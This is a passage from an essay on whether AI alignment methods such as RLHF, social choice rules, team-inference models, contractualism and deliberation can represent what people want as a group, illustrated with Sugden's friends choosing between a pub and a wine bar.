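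In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a team reasoner such as Ann has a planner that uses the pair's reward function to find the best profile for the pair, then does her part in it. A machine could mistake this reward function for Ann's own and act on it when she isn't part of a pair. It might then give her money to someone she has never thought of as a teammate.

### What annotators are asked

Developers can also ask people what they want. The answer may depend on whether the question is "which do you prefer?" or "which is better for us?", but many instructions to annotators contain neither question. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may apply the developers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence on matters such as whether an answer is harmful, or have some authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

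InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an example of the first role. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers", and they looked for annotators who showed at least 75 per cent agreement with their own judgments. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne takes as an example of the second. On Coyne's account, then, the recorded preferences may not represent what the annotators want, either for themselves or as a group.

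The instructions given to annotators can also be unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks an annotator could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own values.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should first check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all, since people often answer survey questions without having an opinion. In their study of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

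But as they point out, consistency checks can't detect annotators who understand a question differently. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean supportive. In the same way, someone who always answers for herself and someone who always answers for her community would both pass these checks. If we then treated their disagreement as a difference in taste, we might give each of them a personalised reward model when we should have asked a clearer question.

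The wording of a question can affect people's answers in simpler tasks too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the question people answered when comparing two courses of action. It concludes that feedback reflects how researchers collect it as well as the preferences people already have.

A few projects have asked people for more than their personal preferences. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four answers to each of several contentious prompts, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. The published data include more than 18,000 pairs of these rankings. OpenAI cautions, however, that it designed the study to reveal individual preferences, which might not take account of wider social effects. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) studied the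 criteria that participants wrote and rated, but did not compare the two rankings.

Such a comparison would be worth making, though "best for the world" doesn't mean quite the same as "better for us". Someone can judge impartially what is best for the world without thinking of herself as part of any group that acts together.

Asking people to predict what others want differs from asking what they want as a group. For *SP-Rank* (2026), 1,152 people voted on questions about geography, films and paintings, and predicted how others would vote. The friends in Sugden's example could all vote for the wine bar, correctly predict that the others would too, and still want to go to the pub as a group. Outside AI training, *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compares 72 people's own priorities with those they attributed to their community. This comes closer to measuring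 what people want as a group, but a person might describe her community's priorities without sharing or acting on them.

No published study appears to have asked annotators both "which do you prefer?" and "which is better for us?" about a group they belong to, then compared the resulting reward models. Flatmates who share an AI assistant would be good participants. Researchers could randomly assign half of them to each question, train a reward model on each set of answers, and test which model better predicts what the flatmates choose together.

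### Are simple models good enough?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most alignment methods assume a person's preferences don't change over time (static), rank every pair of options (complete), are the same in every context (acontextual), and don't depend on other people's preferences or on social norms (asocial).

Part of this complaint is about how developers use the mathematics, because a reward function can include other people's payoffs, as it did in the constructed example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard utility functions that give weight to other people's utilities as only a partial solution. In the terms of team reasoning, such functions are payoff transformations, so the person still asks what *she* should do.

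Some of the other assumptions also make it hard to represent what people want as a group. A group's ranking may be incomplete, as it was for the friends who had never settled how cinemas compare with pubs. A reward that depends only on the present moment can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise or a joint commitment, unless the description of that moment includes it.

There are nevertheless good reasons to use simple models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or doing mathematics homework, where people know how to trade off one value against another. Annotators usually make similarly narrow judgments, such as which answer follows the instructions better. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept the standard model when annotators understand the question in the same way, have stable views, and can express them without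 distortion. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions.

In such cases, it rarely matters whether an annotator answers as "I" or as "we". Someone who wants help with a math problem wants the correct answer, and so does any group she is likely to belong to.

A simple model is also easier to learn from limited data. If developers added several groups, a ranking for each, and a theory of when people identify with them, the model could fit the same choices in many more ways. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that it could then be wrong about people's motives without anybody noticing. And a developer who only wants to predict which of two similar answers people will choose may not need to know their motives.

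This defence weakens as one system does more kinds of work for the same person. An assistant might help one of Sugden's friends with her homework and later plan the group's evening out. Strangers' comparisons may be enough to teach it how to explain algebra well. But if it plans the evening using only the friends' individual preferences, it will book the wine bar.

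## Can alignment methods represent what people want as a group?

An assistant that books the wine bar for Sugden's friends may already have learned each friend's tastes perfectly from comparisons. More comparisons of the same kind won't teach it what the friends want when they go out together, so it needs another way to learn that.

### Combining individual preferences

Social choice theory studies rules for combining several people's rankings into one, and the choice of rule can matter a lot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a case where most users say they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. A majority vote would favour it, but developers might instead give copyright holders a veto. When people disagree about what is harmful, developers could give more weight to those most exposed to the harm, or go by whoever objects most strongly.

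None of these rules gets the friends to the pub. Each friend prefers wine bars, so nobody vetoes or objects to one. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because it would still start from individual rankings, and groups with the same individual rankings can want different things.

Suppose the assistant instead asks each friend "where do we go?" They all put the pub first, and the simplest vote gives the right answer. Everyone is now reporting on the same thing, the group's ranking, so the vote no longer balances competing interests. If four friends say the pub and a newcomer says the wine bar, she may be mistaken about what the group does, or she may be suggesting a change. The vote counts her as outvoted in both cases, but the others should correct her in the first and talk it over with her in the second.

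It may also be unclear what people are reporting when they answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between preferences about one's own welfare, judgments that take everything into account, including morality, and whatever people express when researchers question them. A we-preference needn't be either of the first two. One of the friends can think the pub is worse for her, and no better morally, and still put it first when she answers for the group.

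### Inferring which group is acting

An assistant might instead learn from behaviour whether people are acting as a group. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that does this for two players moving around a grid. A player gains 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each attempted move. The round ends as soon as either player reaches a goal, so both score only if they arrive on the same turn. An observer has to infer cooperation from the players' routes, because no single move counts as cooperating.

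The model gives each player two ways of planning. When she competes, she tries to get the most points for herself, on the assumption that the other player is heading for his goal as if he were alone. When she cooperates, she imagines a single agent that controls both players and has the utility function

*w* × (her utility) + (1 − *w*) × (his utility).

She works out what the group agent would have both players do, then does her part. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Sugden for the idea. They add that the group agent need not exist, since each player only simulates it. Gold and Sugden describe team reasoning the same way.

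An observer can't see how a player is planning (a hidden variable, in statistical terms), but can estimate it from the player's moves with Bayes' rule. This involves multiplying the prior probability of each way of planning by the probability that it would produce those moves.

The same method applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. Suppose the pair's utility is the average payoff and choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. An imagined agent controlling both players would choose mutual cooperation 81 per cent of the time and each outcome in which only one player cooperates 4 per cent of the time, so a team-reasoning Ann cooperates with a probability of 0.85. The self-interested Ann of the earlier example, who expects her partner to cooperate nine times in ten, cooperates with a probability of 0.08. An observer who initially considers the two kinds of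 reasoning equally likely and sees Ann cooperate once should therefore be 91 per cent sure that she is team reasoning.

But the observer has not considered altruists. An altruist also wants the highest average, but asks what she alone should do. With the same expectation about her partner, an altruist cooperates with a probability of 0.93.

| Explanation | Chance that Ann cooperates | Belief after seeing it, two explanations | Belief after seeing it, three explanations |
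|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.08 | 9% | 4% |
| Team reasoning | 0.85 | 91% | 46% |
| Altruism | 0.93 | – | 50% |

The first observer had good evidence that Ann wasn't selfish and mistook it for evidence that she was team reasoning. The model of the grid games has the same weakness, because the only alternative it includes to planning as a pair is competing.

Another worry is how the weight *w* is set. In one of the games, one player has to go around the other, and they end up with 7 and 9 points. If *w* is one half, the imagined agent doesn't mind who goes around, so the players may fail to coordinate. In the model, each player therefore adjusts *w* to fit what happened last time, which makes whoever gave way more likely to do so again, even in a new game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect players who patiently insist on the advantage to gain a greater share. This plausibly explains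 how conventions arise, but an assistant that learned a couple's joint utility function this way might be learning which of them is more stubborn.

With three or more people, the observer also has to work out who is on which team. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, treat this grouping as the hidden variable. In their model, each team acts like one agent whose reward is the sum of its members' rewards, an idea for which they cite Sugden and Bratman. Someone outside the team makes the best reply to what she expects the others to do.

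The model was tested on nine short animated scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20, but at least two hunters have to catch it together and split the points. As each scene unfolded, 37 people in the United States rated whether each pair of hunters was cooperating, and the model rated the same pairs from the same moves.

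The program's judgments closely matched people's, whether all three hunters were working together, only two were, or none. Its judgments also shifted when people's did, for example when a hunter who seemed to be helping to corner a stag turned aside for a hare. People were generally slower to become confident, but in one scene they were quicker to see two hunters as a team, perhaps because people expect more cooperation than the program assumed. The correlation between people's and the program's predictions of the hunters' next moves was above 0.7. A version that could represent only individuals thinking a few steps ahead did worse.

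These results show that the program identifies teams where people do, which is useful for a machine that has to work with people, but they don't show what any hunter was thinking. Because teammates in these scenes had to converge on the same square, a much simpler program that tracked who was approaching whom might also have done well. Such a program would wrongly classify Searle's strangers running to the same shelter as a team. The full model could do better because it can also account for the possibility that each of them just wants to get out of the rain. Shum and colleagues propose further tests in which teammates help each other from a distance, for example by opening doors.

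Working out who is on which team is much harder in larger groups, because three people can divide into teams in five ways, but ten people can in 115,975. Shum and colleagues suggest narrowing the search with cues such as how people dress or what language they speak, and warn that this could introduce biases. An assistant that used these cues might mistake two strangers in similar clothes for a team.

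This model defines a team's reward as the sum of its members' rewards, so it could correctly infer that Sugden's friends were a team and still predict that they would go to the wine bar. *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) takes a more promising approach, based on Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, in which an observer infers the group's goal from what its members do together.

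In their game, three people hunt stags that run faster than they do, so they need to keep chasing the same one. All three score whenever any of them touches a stag. There are one, two or four stags, and the hunters can't talk. Each simulated hunter assigns a probability to each stag being the one "we" are after. She picks a stag at random according to these probabilities, works out how all three hunters should chase it, and does her part. She then revises the probabilities after seeing what everyone did. The hunters have a common target once their separate estimates of which stag "we" are after converge.

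Tang and colleagues compared the "imagined we" model with one in which the hunters shared every reward but did not represent a shared intention. The reward-sharing hunters did well when there was one stag, but when there were more, they mostly hunted poorly and stopped working together. Human hunters kept working together even with four stags, and the "imagined we" hunters behaved more like them. This fits Bacharach's result that people who share a team's payoffs but reason as individuals can fail to coordinate, though a better reward-sharing program might have done well with several stags.

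It is less clear that the model captures joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. If one simulated hunter goes after a different stag, the others become less confident that "we" want the first one. On Gilbert's account, the hunter can't change the group's goal alone, and the others would have standing to rebuke her. An assistant built on this model could learn that Sugden's friends go to pubs. But if one of them went to a wine bar, the assistant might mistake her letting the others down for a change in what the group wants.

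### What people would agree to

Another approach is to look for rules or decisions that a group's members could accept, rather than estimate the group's utility function from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their roles and are negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should act as a good assistant would, admitting when it is unsure what someone wants and not pretending that hard choices have an obvious answer. Their argument is based on contractualism, the view that we should live by principles people could agree on or justify to each other. It doesn't rely on team reasoning, but we can still apply it to Sugden's friends.

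A suitable norm for planning a group's evenings might be to follow its standing habits until the members change them together. Under this norm, the friends would go to the pub, and there would be no need to put a number on how much anyone likes pubs. The norm also includes something like Gilbert's concurrence criterion, which a utility function over venues leaves out.

People may not agree on the norms. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each party can use their own norms and lose only the gains from cooperating. That is reasonable for homework help. But those gains are the purpose of an evening out with friends, and five friends' personal assistants could send each of them to a different wine bar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Somebody would still have to decide whose agreement counts, and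 the paper ends with a warning that we should "make sure that a ‘we’ exists to endorse them".

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, develop the idea of hypothetical agreement in more detail. A contract, as they define it, is one that self-interested people freely join because each expects to be better off than with their best alternative. The ideal contract is the one with the highest product of everyone's gains, as in virtual bargaining. Since it is usually too costly to work this out, a system can use shortcuts such as following a rule, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, or simulating a negotiation. It should choose the method with the highest expected value of

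(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method).

This formula loses an advantage of Nash's theory, whose result doesn't depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. Ann and Ben's evening out has a product of 18 at the restaurant and 24 at the pub. Suppose that following a rule costs nothing and leads to the restaurant, while simulating a negotiation costs 10 and leads to the pub. The rule then scores higher, by 18 to 14. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, which doesn't change the preferences they represent, the negotiation scores higher, by 230 to 180. The system would need a way to compare Ben's utilities with the cost of computing, which the theory doesn't provide.

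Multiplying gains does more to protect a dissenter than adding them. Suppose nine flatmates would each gain 1 from a weekly party and the tenth would lose 8. A system that adds the gains would approve the party, because the sum is 1, while a system that multiplies them would reject it, because the product is −8. However, the product would also be negative if the tenth flatmate lost only 0.01, so she could block the party over a trivial loss. And if two flatmates each lost 8 while the other eight gained 1, the product would be 64, and the system would approve the party. The formula therefore works only with the condition, already in the definition of a contract, that everyone must gain.

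Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can reason in these ways. They wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening a collaborator's protected file when it can't reach her. Breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person it protects, in half of the cases, and only the rule-breaker in the rest. Four models prompted to apply rules used little computation but often gave the wrong answer in the cases of mutual benefit. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly always right but produced the most text. A prompt that let them choose between these methods gave results in between, and helped the smallest model most.

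The experimenters decided which answers were right by considering what the people in each case would agree to. The high scores show that the models can follow this kind of reasoning when told to, but not that a real collaborator would have consented. Her actual consent might matter more to her than a model's prediction of it. In another example Levine and colleagues discuss, every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, which is a much better reason to set aside a noise rule than a prediction that they would agree.

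The difference between actual and hypothetical agreement also matters for Sugden's friends. Someone could store "we go to pubs" in the system as a rule, but the system would treat it as a quick approximation of what the friends would agree to. If it checked, it would find that they all prefer wine bars, and it would then break their rule based on an agreement they had never made. The system could avoid this by asking them whether they want to change the rule.

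### Putting commitments into words

"We go to pubs" is a clear statement of what the friends want, and a language model can read it. Developers already give models written principles, and a principle can mention a group, a promise or a reason without assigning a number to anything. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, see the appeal of written principles but don't think unstructured text is enough.

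In one of their examples, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, and the system is instructed to be helpful. It might give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't specify which sense is meant. The friends' rule similarly leaves open whether it covers birthdays, whether it binds someone who joined last week, and who may change it. The friends could add sentences to answer these questions, but they are unlikely to think of every case in advance.

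Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, as well as what people choose. Citing Sugden and Anderson, they argue that models of individual preference are poorly suited to team reasoning, in which people decide as members of a cooperative group. They also point out that when two communities disagree about free speech, a ranking shows only that one puts it above content moderation and the other below. The ranking omits the arguments about truth, dignity and safety that might lead either community to reconsider.

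The method they describe most fully, moral graph elicitation, comes from earlier work by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who begins with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may, on reflection, care about whether the girl can talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. These judgments form a graph, which an algorithm uses to identify the values that participants collectively consider wisest.

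In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject and suggests that most people can accept losing. But someone can think a procedure is fair without thinking that its result is what "we" want. The participants also answered individually and may not have thought of themselves as a group.

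A thick model also has to exclude some of what people say. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from passing tastes, addictions and political slogans. This could help when friends go to the pub only because they fear what the others think. But it could also lead a system to dismiss a harmless attachment to pubs as habit, although the friends may care about it because it is theirs. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

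One technique they mention suits the pub example. A program can look for norms in collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. If its data showed that all the friends liked wine bars but went to the pub every week, it could infer that they had a rule. It would also infer a rule if each friend wrongly believed that the others liked pubs, so it would be wise to tell them what it had found before treating the rule as theirs.

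### Asking people together

The friends could also settle the matter by talking to each other. In Levine and colleagues' scheme, real negotiation comes closest to the contractualist ideal and requires the most resources. They give the example of citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public discusses a question and recommends a policy. When a decision is new or important, an AI system could ask people to hold such a discussion and use their decision as its target.

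Unlike the other methods, discussion can help a group form a preference. Surveys and observation try to find out what a group already wants, but a group may not want anything in particular until its members talk. On Gilbert's theory, the friends can create a new joint commitment by expressing their readiness to go to pubs together. In Sugden's terms, each friend also gains assurance that the others will do their part. Neither Gilbert nor Sugden was writing about AI alignment, but on both theories, developers have a reason to treat what people decide together as more than a summary of their separate answers.

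This reason applies only to the people who take part. A hundred citizens in an assembly can make a commitment among themselves, but the millions they resemble haven't expressed readiness to join it. If the assembly is a representative sample, a contractualist could use its decision as evidence, perhaps good evidence, of what the public would decide after similar discussion. But the assembly could bind the public in Gilbert's sense only if the public had given it the authority to do so.

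Groups can also silence their members. Suppose three of the friends argue for the pub and the fourth says nothing because she is tired of arguing. If the assistant writes "you all want to go to the pub", it may be attributing to her a wish she doesn't have. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with a model, it becomes hard to distinguish what a person wants from suggestions she merely accepted. The risk may be greater when a model summarises a group's discussion, because each friend may take the summary as evidence of what the others think. The assistant could then cause the misunderstanding that sends people to a pub none of them wants to go to.

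Asking everyone privately afterwards would help, but the answers depend on what the assistant asks. If it asks the fourth friend where she would rather go, she will say the wine bar, as would the others. It should instead ask whether she accepts the pub as the group's plan and whether she wants to be part of it. If she says no, the assistant can still book a table for the other three. It would be wrong to tell her that she wants to come because "we" do.

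Some group decisions are harder to opt out of. If four flatmates share a heating system and one wants it cooler than the others do, she still has to live at the temperature they choose. An assistant can carry out the decision if she agreed beforehand to settle such things by majority vote. It should still record that she disagreed, so that it doesn't turn up the heating when she is home alone.

Researchers could test how much discussion adds by extending the experiment with flatmates who share an assistant. In some households, each flatmate would answer for themselves. In others, each would answer for the household, and in the rest, the flatmates would discuss the questions before answering. Researchers could then check which answers best predicted what the flatmates later did together. They should also ask each flatmate, in private, whether the assistant was right about what "we" want, because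 an assistant could predict a household's behaviour well by learning who usually gives in.
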